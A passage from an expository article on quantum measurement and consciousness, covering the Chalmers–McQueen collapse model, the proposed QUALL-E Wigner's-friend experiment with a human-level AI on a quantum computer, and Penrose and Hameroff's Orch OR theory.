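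They need the Q-shape because two different experiences could have the same Φ. Somebody might be equally conscious when looking at a green screen and a blue one, and a rule that depended only on Φ would not collapse a superposition of the two experiences. *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018) uses a simpler collapse term that depends on the amount of consciousness. Kent (2020) defends this approach for human beings in *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness*. Brains are noisy, and blue and green call up different memories, so the two experiences would almost never have exactly the same Φ for long. Nobody can yet calculate Φ for a brain, so it's an open question whether the small differences would cause collapse quickly enough.

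Under the version of IIT in the model, the simplest conscious system has two units, A and B, that swap values at every step, so the state (1,0), in which A is 1 and B is 0, is followed by (0,1). The Q-shape records what each unit's present value implies about the pair's next and previous states when the other unit's value is random. In the state (1,0), A's value implies that B will be 1 next, so the next state is (0,1) or (1,1) with equal probability. In the state (0,0), A's value implies that the next state is (0,0) or (1,0) with equal probability. B's contribution is the same in both cases, so the two Q-shapes differ in half their entries, whereas those of (0,0) and (1,1) differ in all of them. All four states have the same Φ.

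In *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, McQueen and the physicists Ian Durham and Markus Müller give a circuit that would put this pair into a superposition of different conscious states. It is a swap gate whose outputs feed back into its inputs. Start A in |0⟩ and B in (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, and one step later the pair is in the state

(|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2

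They call this Schrödinger's dyad. It could consist of two photons in a pair of crossed optical cables, whose polarizations are the values. The cables don't touch, so if the units are the photons, neither influences the other and Φ is zero. If the units are the places A and B, the value at each place determines the next value at the other, and Φ is above zero. The paper favours places, on the principle that the description with the greatest Φ is the right one. It is hard to believe that crossing two cables creates an experience, or that physical collapse depends on how we choose to describe the cables. This is more a problem for IIT than for the idea that consciousness causes collapse.

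### Collapse rates for four conscious states

The dyad also reveals a problem with the rule that superpositions of more different experiences collapse faster. Suppose each of its four states is assigned a single number, as in the formula for Γ, and (0,0) is assigned 0. The states (0,1) and (1,0) differ equally from (0,0) but more from each other, so their numbers must be equally far above and below 0. The state (1,1) differs from each of those two as much as (0,0) does, so it must also be assigned 0. A superposition of (0,0) and (1,1) would then never collapse, even though their experiences differ the most.

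Assigning the numbers 2, 0, 4 and 6 to (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) makes every collapse at least as fast as it should be. But a superposition of (0,1) and (1,1) then collapses nine times as fast as one of (0,0) and (0,1), although the two experiences differ by the same amount in both pairs.

Two numbers per state, one for A and one for B, solve the problem for the dyad, because the four states then form the corners of a square. McQueen, Durham and Müller allow three numbers, but two are enough because the four Q-shapes lie in a plane. A rule that covers all systems needs a number for every independent feature of a Q-shape. For n units with d possible values each, that can take (2ⁿ − 1)(2dⁿ + 1) numbers, which is 27 for two units with two values and 385 for three units with three. In quantum versions of IIT, two units with two values can take 99. Pearle's original model needs only the distribution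 of mass, whereas the Q-shape also depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances.

IIT has also changed since Chalmers and McQueen adopted it. In version 4.0, all four states of the dyad have the same conscious structure, so Schrödinger's dyad is no longer a superposition of different experiences. But the number of features to track grows even faster. One five-unit example has more than 13,000 relations among the elements of its experience. None of this refutes the collapse theory, but it makes it much less appealing as a simple, testable theory.

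### How a quantum computer would fail

Large quantum computations would eventually superpose different conscious states, so the theory predicts that a universal quantum computer can't work at every scale. Collapse wouldn't change the dyad's values, but it would destroy the interference between them. After a time t, A would pass the interference test with probability (1 + e^(−Γt))/2, which falls from 100% towards 50% as t increases.

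Ordinary decoherence does the same thing. For the dyad, the rule with two numbers gives exactly the same statistics as independent noise of equal strength on each qubit, so a failed test would not reveal the cause. The experimenters would need a control, such as uncrossing the cables so that each photon returns to its own starting place, with everything else unchanged. According to the model's version of IIT, the consciousness would disappear and so should the collapse, while the noise would remain. With larger systems, they could check whether superpositions of experiences collapse faster when the experiences differ more, but McQueen, Durham and Müller expect the necessary calculations to be intractable. They suggest that nature may follow only a rough version of the rule, in which case this check would fail even if consciousness did cause collapse.

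Whether error correction would hide the effect depends on where collapse acts. If it affects a few physical qubits at a time, it amounts to extra noise, which the machine corrects as long as the total error rate stays below the threshold. The operators would notice only that their hardware was slightly worse than expected. If collapse instead acts on the mental states of a simulated person, which the machine stores in its logical qubits, a logical qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 would drop to |0⟩ or |1⟩. Both are valid encoded states, so every error check would still pass even though the computation had gone wrong, and a bigger code wouldn't help. If this happened only when the program simulated a mind, and never with an equally large program that didn't, noise would be a poor explanation.

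IIT would probably predict the first kind of failure, since it ties consciousness to the causal structure of the hardware. Theories on which running the right computation is enough for consciousness would predict the second kind. Chalmers and McQueen note that a brain simulation on a quantum computer would test only these computational theories, because collapse might depend on a biological feature that the simulation leaves out.

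Existing experiments limit the theory. Interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms rules out fast collapse for views on which every particle's position involves consciousness. In 2016, physicists built a quantum gate that can be in a superposition of swapping and not swapping two qubits, but it has no feedback, so its Φ is apparently zero. Chalmers and McQueen think that some feasible computation will superpose Q-shapes and still show interference. This would refute the combination of standard IIT and fast collapse. A defender could then say that consciousness begins at a higher value of Φ, and could raise the threshold again after the next experiment, but each change would make the theory less attractive.

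### Objections and replies

Many physicists object that the theory makes the mind non-physical. Chalmers and McQueen reply that consciousness could instead be a complex physical property that triggers collapse. They also see a circularity in the usual case against dualism. Physicists reject consciousness-collapse theories for being dualist, while philosophers reject dualism because physics leaves no role for a non-physical mind. Causing collapse may be such a role, so neither argument works against someone who accepts both dualism and consciousness-collapse. This is a good reply to the objection, but it gives no positive reason to think that a non-physical mind has that role.

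*Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025) argues that quantum mechanics doesn't need consciousness, because pilot-wave theory reproduces quantum phenomena without it. Chalmers and McQueen respond that if the existence of alternatives were enough to reject an interpretation, we would have to reject them all. They count it as a benefit that their theory gives consciousness something to do, though its role is quite limited, because it selects among the available outcomes with fixed probabilities. They concede that beings without experience would behave exactly as we do, and would even say they were conscious, if their brain states triggered the same collapses.

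Other objections apply to collapse theories in general. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) notes that these theories need new constants and are hard to reconcile with relativity. Chalmers and McQueen set such problems aside, since they hope only to make their theory about as viable as its better-known rivals. It currently looks less viable, because it has the same problems as those rivals and also depends on an unsettled theory of consciousness.

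The objection closest to Wigner's own worry is that the gradual rule brings back the superposed experiences he thought absurd. Chalmers and McQueen suggest provisionally accepting such experiences, as physicists accepted superposed physical states that nobody could picture. They also mention a variant in which a superposed brain state comes with one definite experience, chosen at random, and the brain collapses to the matching state after a short delay. Kent raises another possibility, that consciousness vanishes while a large superposition of different experiences lasts. This fits awkwardly with the claim that consciousness causes collapse, because consciousness would be absent just when it was needed to cause one. The possibility is still coherent, and nobody would notice the gap, since memories formed after a collapse come from the brain state that survives it. Someone who had been in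 a superposition of seeing a blue screen and seeing a green one would remember seeing only one of them.

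## The proposed experiment with a human-level AI on a quantum computer

On Chalmers and McQueen's theory, no quantum computer can hold a simulated person in a large superposition for long. Wiseman and colleagues have designed an experiment that would test this. If it worked, anyone who accepted the result would also have to give up one of four common beliefs about minds and causes. The participant would be QUALL-E, a human-level AI running on a quantum computer. Like Deutsch's observer, QUALL-E would observe a qubit, and the operators could then reverse the observation. Wiseman and colleagues don't trust the note that Deutsch used as evidence, and would instead compare results from two distant places.

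### A run of the experiment

People first talk to QUALL-E until they are satisfied that it is as intelligent as they are. The computer doesn't need to run reversibly at this stage. Each run then goes as follows.

1. A source prepares two qubits in the entangled state (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2. It sends one to QUALL-E and the other to a physicist called Bob, who is about a light-second away, somewhat closer than the Moon.
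2. QUALL-E looks at its qubit, thinks about the value, and sends a message containing the value to Alice, who sits near the computer. Nothing else may leave the machine. This takes about a second.
3. Alice chooses at random whether to ask or to reverse. If she asks, she reads the message and records QUALL-E's value as her own result.
4. If she reverses, she sends the message back unread and the computer runs backwards for about a second, until QUALL-E has not yet looked. QUALL-E then passes her the qubit, and she performs the interference test on it.
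5. Bob chooses at random between two measurements of his own qubit. He is far enough away that no light signal from his choice can reach Alice before she has her result, or the other way round.

The message would have ruined Deutsch's experiment because it contains the value. Here it does no harm, because Alice hands it back and the reversal erases it. The reversal also has to undo QUALL-E's reaction to the value, which can be elaborate. In one of Wiseman and colleagues' examples, QUALL-E has been telling itself that a 1 means somebody loves it, so a 0 makes it sad and a 1 delights it.

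### The inequality

Score each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. Let A₁ be Alice's result when she asks and A₂ her result when she reverses, and let B₁ and B₂ be Bob's results for his two measurements. Angle brackets denote averages over many runs. In the form used by Laux and Cavalcanti (2026) in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, the Local Friendliness inequality is

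S = −⟨A₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₂⟩ − ⟨A₂B₁⟩ − ⟨A₂B₂⟩ − 2 ≤ 0

S is large when the results match for A₁ and B₂ but differ for the other three combinations. At S = 0, the results fit this pattern in 75% of runs, averaged over the four combinations.

The bound holds if QUALL-E's look always produces one real value, c, before Alice chooses. Take the runs in which c has a particular value, and let b₁ and b₂ be Bob's average results in those runs. When Alice asks, her result is c itself, so the two terms with A₁ come to c(b₂ − b₁), which is at most |b₂ − b₁|. When she reverses, let a be her average result. Because probabilities can't be negative, two results with averages a and b have an average product of at least |a + b| − 1. The two terms with A₂ therefore come to at most

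(1 − |a + b₁|) + (1 − |a + b₂|) ≤ 2 − |b₂ − b₁|

The four terms add up to at most 2, so S ≤ 0. The argument uses the same b₁ and b₂ whether Alice asks or reverses, which is legitimate if c already exists when she chooses and her choice affects neither c nor Bob's results.

Quantum theory predicts a violation. Each measurement corresponds to an angle, and the correlation between two results is the cosine of the difference between their angles. Asking corresponds to 0° and the interference test to 270°. If Bob uses 135° and 45°, each of the four terms contributes 1/√2, which gives

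S = 4/√2 − 2 = 2√2 − 2 ≈ 0.828

This is the quantum maximum, and it means that the results have the desired relation in 85.4% of runs.

In the 1960s, John Bell and others derived inequalities of the same form for ordinary pairs of entangled particles, and experiments have violated them many times. But Bell's 1964 derivation assumes that every measurement has a predetermined result, even if nobody performs it. Many physicists deny this, a position Asher Peres summed up as "unperformed experiments have no results". That objection doesn't apply here, because QUALL-E performs its measurement in every run, before Alice decides what to do. The Local Friendliness assumptions are also weaker than Bell's in general. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) explains that when each side has three measurements to choose from, some correlations break Bell's limits but still respect Local Friendliness.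 According to *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026), the theorem is as rigorous as Bell's.

### Six assumptions that can't all be true

Kok-Wei Bong, Wiseman, Cavalcanti and others first proved the theorem in 2020. They assumed that whatever somebody observes is a single fact, not relative to anyone or anything, but they didn't define an observer. A sceptic could therefore deny that the friend in any particular experiment had observed anything. The newer theorem replaces that principle with three assumptions about thoughts. Its full list is:

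- Local Agency: a properly randomized choice has no correlation with relevant events outside its future light cone, meaning events that light from the choice could not reach.
- Physicalism (called Physical Supervenience in the published version): every thought depends on physical events in a brain or computer, within a limited region of space and time.
- Ego Absolutism: "My communicable thoughts are absolutely real." Each reader should take "my" to mean their own.
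- Friendliness: if an independent party shows, in open-ended conversation, cognitive ability at least equal to mine, then it has thoughts, and those it communicates are as real as mine.
- Human-Level AI: a digital computer can run one.
- Universal Quantum Computing: it is possible at very large scale and very high speed.

If you are sure of your own thoughts, Friendliness implies that QUALL-E's communicated thoughts are equally real. Under Physicalism, those thoughts occur inside the computer before Alice chooses. QUALL-E's value is then a real event that her choice can't influence, and the bound follows from Local Agency. With the AI running on a quantum computer, the experiment could violate that bound.

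A lot depends on what counts as communicating, because nobody reads QUALL-E's message in the runs that Alice reverses. Wiseman and colleagues argue that sending an email communicates your thoughts even if the recipient never opens it. The comparison is a little strained, since the unopened email still exists afterwards and QUALL-E's message doesn't. The assumptions also don't guarantee that a detector's click is real, so Alice and Bob have to be people, or at least human-level AIs, who think about their results.

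Wiseman and colleagues match each assumption with an approach to quantum theory that rejects it, and arguably rejects only that one:

| Approach | What it gives up | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot-wave theory | Local Agency | A choice in one place can instantly affect particles elsewhere |
| Albert and Loewer's single-mind version of many worlds | Physicalism | A non-physical mind follows one branch, and the physical state doesn't determine which |
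| Everett's relative states, QBism, relational views | Ego Absolutism | My thoughts are real only relative to a branch, to me or to some other system |
| Spontaneous collapse | Friendliness | QUALL-E has no definite thought, though a person in its place would |
| Roger Penrose's theory | Human-Level AI | Human intelligence needs a physical process that no computer can carry out |
| Chalmers and McQueen's theory | Universal Quantum Computing | Collapse destroys superpositions of different experiences |

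The experiment could work even if spontaneous collapse theories are true, because error correction would undo the collapses along with other noise. Nothing in the physical state would then pick out one of QUALL-E's two thoughts. A person who looked at the same qubit would soon have a definite thought, because nothing corrects collapses in a brain. On these theories, QUALL-E could converse as well as we do without having thoughts as real as ours.

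Evans notes in *What is it like to be unitarily reversed?* that some people draw the relativist conclusion from theorems of this kind that no absolute, "God's eye" description of reality is possible.

Wiseman and colleagues think their theorem also refutes Christopher Fuchs and Peres's slogan that quantum theory needs no interpretation, because it involves rejecting none of the six assumptions. The argument works against someone who accepts all six, but a physicist who declines to interpret quantum theory could also decline to say whether thoughts are absolutely real.

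### Why thoughts and not consciousness

Wigner wrote about his friend's consciousness, but Wiseman and colleagues write about thoughts, which they consider easier to identify and less controversial. They wanted to avoid disputes about what consciousness is or whether it exists, and they suspected that people would be reluctant to attribute it to a machine. They also didn't want to judge whether QUALL-E's sensations resemble ours.

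Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, doubts that the theorem avoids being about consciousness. Ego Absolutism, the assumption that my thoughts are absolutely real, rests on Descartes's point that I am surer of my own thoughts than of anything else, which is true only of conscious thoughts. People can also reveal thoughts and perceptions they aren't aware of, as in blindsight, where patients respond correctly to things they say they can't see. If "thoughts" includes these, there is little reason to call thoughts absolutely real, but if it excludes them, the theorem is about consciousness.

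Kent would therefore add "conscious" to the assumptions. He would also require QUALL-E to give persuasive evidence of honesty, because somebody could program it to talk sincerely about everything except qubits. But he is unsure whether Friendliness is true with "conscious" added. A future mathematical theory of consciousness might imply that a human-level AI is more conscious than we are, less conscious, or not conscious at all, depending on its design. He concludes that the experiment can't be truly persuasive without an evidence-based theory of consciousness. This seems right if the question is what a superposed mind experiences. The original experiment could cast doubt on whether QUALL-E's thoughts are absolute facts, but it wouldn't show whether QUALL-E feels anything.

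Kent also finds a gap in Physicalism. Brain activity disturbs the surrounding electromagnetic and gravitational fields, and those disturbances might correlate with mental states as closely as neural activity does. The evidence that minds depend on brains would then fit equally well with the idea that minds depend on these fields, which can spread far beyond the head.

### One QUALL-E or two

Kent's most serious objection is that the number of thinkers might change during a run. Suppose that when QUALL-E looks, there are temporarily two QUALL-Es, one who sees 0 and one who sees 1, and that only one remains after Alice has acted. Both have absolutely real thoughts, so Ego Absolutism and Friendliness still hold. But the derivation of the inequality needs a single value c that Alice learns when she asks. Here both values occur in every run, and her question determines only which QUALL-E she ends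 up talking to. There may have been no fact about that before she asked. The remaining assumptions then rule out only faster-than-light signals, which quantum correlations can't carry, so the correlations don't contradict those assumptions.

Unlike the many-worlds interpretation, Kent imagines a single world with one Alice and one Bob, in which only QUALL-E is duplicated, like a traveller in the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiments about scanning and copying people. He thinks the idea arises naturally in some collapse theories in which reality consists of mass spread out in space. In those theories, a superposed human friend would be two people, each with half the normal density. Kent sees no obvious reason why a half-density person wouldn't be conscious if a full-density one is.

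Awkwardly, these theories imply that an ordinary measurement leaves a copy of the observer whose density shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Kent doesn't want these copies to be conscious, because every observer would then continue to have faint conscious duplicates. He suggests that a copy might stop being conscious once it is fainter than the microscopic noise around it. This suggestion is speculative, but the objection doesn't depend on it, because a proof of the theorem has to exclude duplicates explicitly.

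Kent proposes an extra assumption, "unique continuation of personal identity", that a conscious observer has at most one conscious successor at any later time and one conscious predecessor at any earlier time. Fewer people may accept this than accept the original assumptions, and he admits that it looks tailored to rule out a natural way of thinking about Wigner's friend.

Laux and Cavalcanti's wording of the 2020 principle could be a partial reply. They write that if Alice sees "spin up", it is not the case that she also saw "spin down". This rules out duplicates if they count as the same observer. Kent would count them as two people, each with one result, so his extra assumption still seems necessary.

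In *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, Jones and Müller (2024) argue that duplication makes "my thoughts" ambiguous even without quantum theory. They imagine a species whose members reproduce by splitting in two, with each half remembering the same earlier life. Its language would probably treat persons differently than ours does. Jones and Müller think the underlying problem is that our theories sometimes can't give a single set of joint probabilities for what all the agents observe. In their view, this problem also arises outside quantum theory, but violations of the Local Friendliness inequality are specific to quantum theory.

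### Six hundred years for one second of thought

QUALL-E has to run reversibly for about a second, and Alice then needs another second if she reverses it. The resource estimate, led by Eleanor Rieffel of NASA, starts from the human brain. Published figures for the brain's memory vary enormously, but many are within a factor of a hundred or so of 10¹⁵ bits. For speed, Rieffel and her co-authors follow Joseph Carlsmith, who judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second would be enough to match the brain. The rest follows in steps:

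- One floating-point operation on 64-bit numbers takes about 10⁴ elementary logic gates, so a second of thought takes about 10¹⁹ gates.
- To make the computation reversible, the machine stores one extra bit for each gate. This brings the total to about 10¹⁹ qubits before error correction, or three times as many with working space. Bennett's checkpoints would save most of these qubits, but would make the computation slower.
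- About 10⁸ gates can run at once, so the computation has about 10¹¹ consecutive steps. Moving qubits to where the machine needs them, and building each gate from simpler ones, raises this to about 10¹⁴.
- Each step takes about 189 microseconds on an error-corrected machine, which makes 1.9 × 10¹⁰ seconds.

QUALL-E would therefore need almost 600 years to do one second's worth of thinking. Bob would have to be hundreds of light-years away, so that no signal could pass between the two sides in time. Error correction typically takes about 1,000 physical qubits for each protected one, so the machine would need roughly 3 × 10²² physical qubits. Each protected qubit would need an error rate of about 10⁻³⁵ per step, compared with the record failure rate of 0.0005% on Helios.

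Wiseman and colleagues think that better hardware and error correction could make QUALL-E 10⁴ to 10⁶ times faster. Exploiting the structure of a particular AI might gain another factor of 10³ or 10⁴. At the optimistic end, these gains together would bring QUALL-E up to human speed.

If a smaller AI needed only 10¹² operations per second, a second of its thought would take four or five months, but Carlsmith doesn't rule out a requirement of 10²¹. The assumption that human-level AI is possible has become much easier to accept since Wiseman and colleagues wrote. Today's language models also give some reason to hope for a shorter computation, because they mostly multiply large matrices, and a machine can do much of that work in parallel. A second of conversation might therefore need far fewer than 10¹¹ consecutive steps.

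Lower error rates would help less, because the estimate already assumes physical error rates a hundred times below the threshold. Another tenfold improvement would make each step only about a third faster. Trapped-ion machines like Helios are also usually much slower than the superconducting hardware in the estimate. Laux and Cavalcanti concluded in November 2026 that AI has advanced remarkably but quantum computers "lag far behind". *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (October 2026) places the experiment "in the realm of science fiction" for the foreseeable future. Wiseman and colleagues had hoped the experiment was decades rather than centuries away, which now looks optimistic unless there is a much more efficient way to run a mind reversibly.

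### Consent

Friendliness applies only to a system that people could plausibly regard as their equal, so the experimenters can't treat QUALL-E as equipment. Wiseman and colleagues list objections that QUALL-E might raise. It could be disturbed by what the result would imply about the reality of its thoughts. Each reversal might take away a second of its life or be unpleasant. Worst of all, the reversal might destroy the QUALL-E that saw the qubit and replace it with a new one. Wiseman and colleagues call ignoring such concerns "grossly immoral".

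They therefore require QUALL-E's consent and an ethics committee's approval, and suggest that QUALL-E may need the option to withdraw at any point in any run. The project could continue only if withdrawals were rare. They expect that by then people will have settled the ethics of erasing the memories of AIs on ordinary computers. Consent also makes the data more trustworthy, because the experiment relies on QUALL-E looking at the qubit and thinking about it before sending the message. They would prefer several willing AIs, so that others could replicate the result.

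At human speed, QUALL-E would lose little time. If everything worked perfectly, about 100 runs would put S three standard errors above zero, and Alice would reverse QUALL-E in about half of them. But it is hard to see how QUALL-E could give fully informed consent. Since a reversal leaves no memory of itself, no earlier participant could tell QUALL-E whether it was unpleasant.

The right to withdraw could also weaken the interference. QUALL-E might object after seeing 0 but not after seeing 1, so anyone who checked for an objection would learn something about the value. The experimenters could avoid this by asking for consent only before QUALL-E looks, but then the QUALL-E that saw the qubit would have no say in its own reversal.

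### Tests with much simpler friends

Bong and colleagues included an experiment with photons in their 2020 paper. The observed qubit was a photon's polarization, and the "friend" was the path the same photon took. A polarizing beam-splitter sends the photon one way or the other depending on its polarization, so the path records the value, and the experimenters can undo this recording. The results violated several Local Friendliness inequalities, one of them even with about 20% added noise. Bong and colleagues called this a proof of principle, since few people think that a photon's path observes anything. In relational quantum mechanics, however, any system that acquires information about another can count as an observer. Someone who accepts that has good reason to think Local Friendliness has already failed.

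In 2024, Zeng, Labib and Russo moved the test onto quantum computers and made the friend larger. They measured its size by its "branch factor", which increases as the two branches become easier to tell apart and harder to recombine. They reported violations up to a branch factor of 16, whereas the photon's path has a branch factor of 0. QUALL-E's branch factor would be enormous, though nobody knows its exact value.

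Laux and Cavalcanti instead gave the friend something to do. Their agents ran on ibm_marrakesh, an IBM quantum processor:

- The reflex agent copies the qubit's value into its memory, then uses the memory to set a switch on or off.
- The guessing agent records the value and predicts what it will see when it looks again. In between, the circuit rotates the qubit so that the second value has a 75% chance of matching the first. The agent therefore guesses the value it has just seen.
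- The betting agent buys a ticket that pays 1 if the second look gives 1. It pays ¼ if it first saw 0 and ¾ if it first saw 1, which are the fair prices according to quantum theory.
- A control agent plays the same betting game but always pays ¾.

When Alice reverses the observation, she also undoes the guess or the bet. Each agent went through ten sets of 10,000 runs on the processor.

| Agent | S with simulated noise | S on the processor | Two-qubit gates when Alice reverses |
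|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 0.679 | 0.465 ± 0.009 | 5 |
| Guessing | 0.666 | 0.435 ± 0.013 | 7 |
| Always pays ¾ | 0.676 | 0.378 ± 0.019 | 7 |
| Betting | 0.663 | 0.306 ± 0.012 | 9 |

All four values exceed the bound of 0. Even the betting agent's 0.306 means the results have the desired relation in 78.8% of runs, against a limit of 75%. The agents also mostly performed their tasks in the runs where Alice asked. The reflex agent's switch matched its memory 95.8% of the time, and the guessing agent was right 71.5% of the time, close to the ideal 75%. Alice sometimes misreads an agent's memory, which raises the bound by four times the error rate. With an estimated error rate of about 2%, the bound becomes at most 0.1, still far below the measured values.

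The tests have loopholes. Alice's and Bob's qubits were on the same chip, but closing this loophole for the longest circuit would have required them to be about 1.8 km apart. The same chip also generated their random choices, so these may not have been independent of everything else.

None of these agents has anything like a thought. The betting agent's memory is two qubits, and the experimenters worked out the odds in advance and built the betting policy into the gates. Someone who thinks only minds make observations can therefore accept every number in the table and still believe in Local Friendliness. The experiments count against the idea that storing information and acting on it is enough to collapse a superposition, at least in systems of a few qubits.

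S fell as the agents became more sophisticated. Ordinary noise would produce this, since more sophisticated agents need more gates. But S fell further than the noise simulation predicted, most likely because the simulation leaves out some of the processor's errors, though Laux and Cavalcanti can't exclude an additional effect of the agent's complexity. Laux and Cavalcanti suggest that if Wigner was right and new physics begins with observers, it might appear somewhere between agents like these and QUALL-E. Here too, experimenters would need a control circuit that has just as many gates but doesn't observe or decide anything.

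## Penrose and Hameroff's theory of collapse in microtubules

The physicist Roger Penrose argues that no digital computer can do everything a human mind does, so if he is right, nobody will ever build QUALL-E. Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have developed this idea into a theory of consciousness called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. "Reduction" means collapse, and "objective" means that it happens whether or not anybody is observing. Wigner proposed that consciousness causes collapse, but Penrose and Hameroff think gravity causes it, and that a conscious moment is an organized kind of collapse inside the brain's neurons.

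The theory is a chain of claims:

1. Human understanding is not computable.
2. Collapse is the only place in physics where a non-computable process could be at work.
3. A superposition of two arrangements of mass collapses by itself, after a time that depends on gravity.
4. Every such collapse involves a tiny element of experience.
5. Microtubules organize these collapses into conscious moments.

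A writer in New Scientist (2024) faults Hameroff for presenting Orch OR as a single package when it is a series of independent proposals. Gravity could cause collapse even if Penrose is wrong about human understanding. But consciousness can't work as Orch OR describes unless gravity causes collapse and microtubules can hold the superpositions.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no computer program can prove every truth of arithmetic unless it also proves falsehoods. Suppose F is a program that proves statements of arithmetic and never contradicts itself. Gödel constructed a sentence, G, that amounts to "F never proves this sentence". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which would contradict G. Since F never contradicts itself, it never proves G, which means that G is true.

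Penrose applied this to people in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He supposes that F can prove everything that human mathematicians can know to be true. But they can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true even though F can't prove it, so F doesn't match them. The same argument applies to any other program, so Penrose concludes that no computation can capture human understanding.

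Most logicians and philosophers who have examined this argument reject it. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, meaning that F never contradicts itself, and F can prove that much too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematicians would have to know that F is consistent. Because F matches everything they can know, they would have to know that their own reasoning, taken as a whole, never leads to a contradiction, and nobody knows this. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that people can believe false ideas, so human mathematical understanding need not be consistent. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, so what matters is what they could establish with enough care. But they would then have to know that their most careful reasoning is consistent.

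The Gödel argument doesn't by itself lead to quantum physics. Textbook collapse is random, and a computer can use a random-number generator too, so Penrose needs collapse to select its outcome in a way that is neither computable nor random. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, attribute the selection to "some non-computational new physics", which nobody has yet formulated. Their equations give the average time before a collapse but don't determine which outcome occurs. The Gödel argument motivates the search for new physics, but the parts of Orch OR that physicists can test don't depend on it.

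### How long a superposition lasts

In general relativity, mass curves space and time. If a stone is in a superposition of two places, two slightly different spacetimes are in superposition too. Quantum theory describes how a state changes over time, and Penrose argues that two different spacetimes have no well-defined time in common. He treats the mismatch as an uncertainty in the energy of the superposition, which therefore decays like a radioactive nucleus. Its average lifetime is

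τ ≈ ħ/E_G

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two distributions of mass. For a rigid object, E_G is the energy needed to pull the object away from an exact copy occupying the same space, against their mutual gravity, until they are as far apart as the two parts of the superposition. The physicist Lajos Diósi had already reached essentially the same formula in a different way.

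In Penrose's theory, an isolated electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years, whereas a superposed 10 kg cat would collapse in less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds. Christof Koch and Klaus Hepp challenged Orch OR by asking where in an observer's brain the collapse would happen if she looked at a cat that was both dead and alive. Hameroff and Penrose reply that the cat would be one or the other long before she looked.

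For the brain, Hameroff and Penrose choose the lifetime first and work out the mass. Brain activity that accompanies consciousness often has a rhythm of about 40 cycles per second, which suggests one conscious moment every 25 milliseconds:

E_G ≈ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ J·s)/(0.025 s) ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ J

This is about a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature, and critics have asked how anything so weak could affect a protein. Hameroff and Penrose answer that E_G doesn't push anything. It is an uncertainty in energy, and its only role is to set the lifetime. (They give its value as 10⁻²⁹ joules, over 2,000 times too large for their own formula, but their count of proteins fits the smaller figure.)

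Most of an atom's mass is in its nucleus, so the count starts with nuclei. Hameroff and Penrose assume that each nucleus is in a superposition of two positions 2.5 femtometres (2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres) apart, about the radius of a carbon nucleus. The self-energy of one carbon nucleus is then roughly Gm²/a, where G is the gravitational constant, m is the mass of the nucleus and a is 2.5 femtometres. This is about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, so a collapse in 25 milliseconds requires about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. One tubulin weighs as much as roughly 9,000 carbon atoms, which gives about 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose's figure is 2 × 10¹⁰, which is close enough for such a rough estimate.

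A faster collapse needs more tubulins. The table uses the figures in Hameroff (1998), *Quantum computation in brain microtubules?*, and extends them to a much shorter collapse time.

| Time to collapse | Tubulins needed | Neurons, if a million tubulins in each take part |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | 10⁹ | 1,000 |
| 100 ms | 5 × 10⁹ | 5,000 |
| 25 ms | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 20,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ s | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 50 billion |

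The figure of 20,000 neurons agrees with neuroscientists' estimates that 10,000 to 100,000 neurons work together in a conscious perception. This agreement is not evidence for the theory, because the figure depends on the fraction of a neuron's tubulins that take part, which nobody has measured and which Hameroff and Penrose were free to choose. In 1998 Hameroff estimated that a neuron contains 10 million tubulins and supposed that 10% of them take part. In 2014 he and Penrose estimated a billion tubulins per neuron and supposed that 0.1% take part. Both versions give a million participating tubulins per neuron and therefore the same 20,000 neurons.

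### Microtubules and orchestration

Penrose's 1989 book didn't identify any part of the brain that could do this. Hameroff recalls reading it and thinking that microtubules "fit the bill perfectly". A microtubule is a tube 25 nanometres wide, and its wall usually has 13 columns of tubulin. Cells use microtubules as scaffolding and tracks for moving cargo. Dividing cells take them apart and rebuild them, but neurons don't divide, so theirs can last indefinitely.

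Hameroff had already suggested that microtubules process information. In his simulations, each tubulin switches between two states depending on the states of its six neighbours. If a billion tubulins switched ten million times a second, one neuron could perform 10¹⁶ operations per second, a conventional estimate for the entire brain. This figure is calculated, not measured, and assumes that tubulins behave like switches.

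The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland objected that colchicine, a gout drug that interferes with microtubules, doesn't make patients unconscious. Hameroff and Penrose reply that the drug doesn't reach the brain, and that animals do suffer severe cognitive impairment when researchers infuse it there directly. This answers the objection, but the impairment could also occur simply because neurons need their internal skeleton to work normally.

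According to Orch OR, the process leading to a conscious moment begins when signals at a neuron's synapses set the states of its tubulins. The tubulins enter a superposition and work together like the qubits of a quantum computer, while proteins attached to the microtubules tune the process. The superposition spreads to other neurons through gap junctions, which are tiny channels between cells. Once it is large enough and has lasted long enough, it collapses, leaving all the tubulins in a single pattern. The collapse is the moment of experience, and the resulting pattern influences whether the neurons fire.

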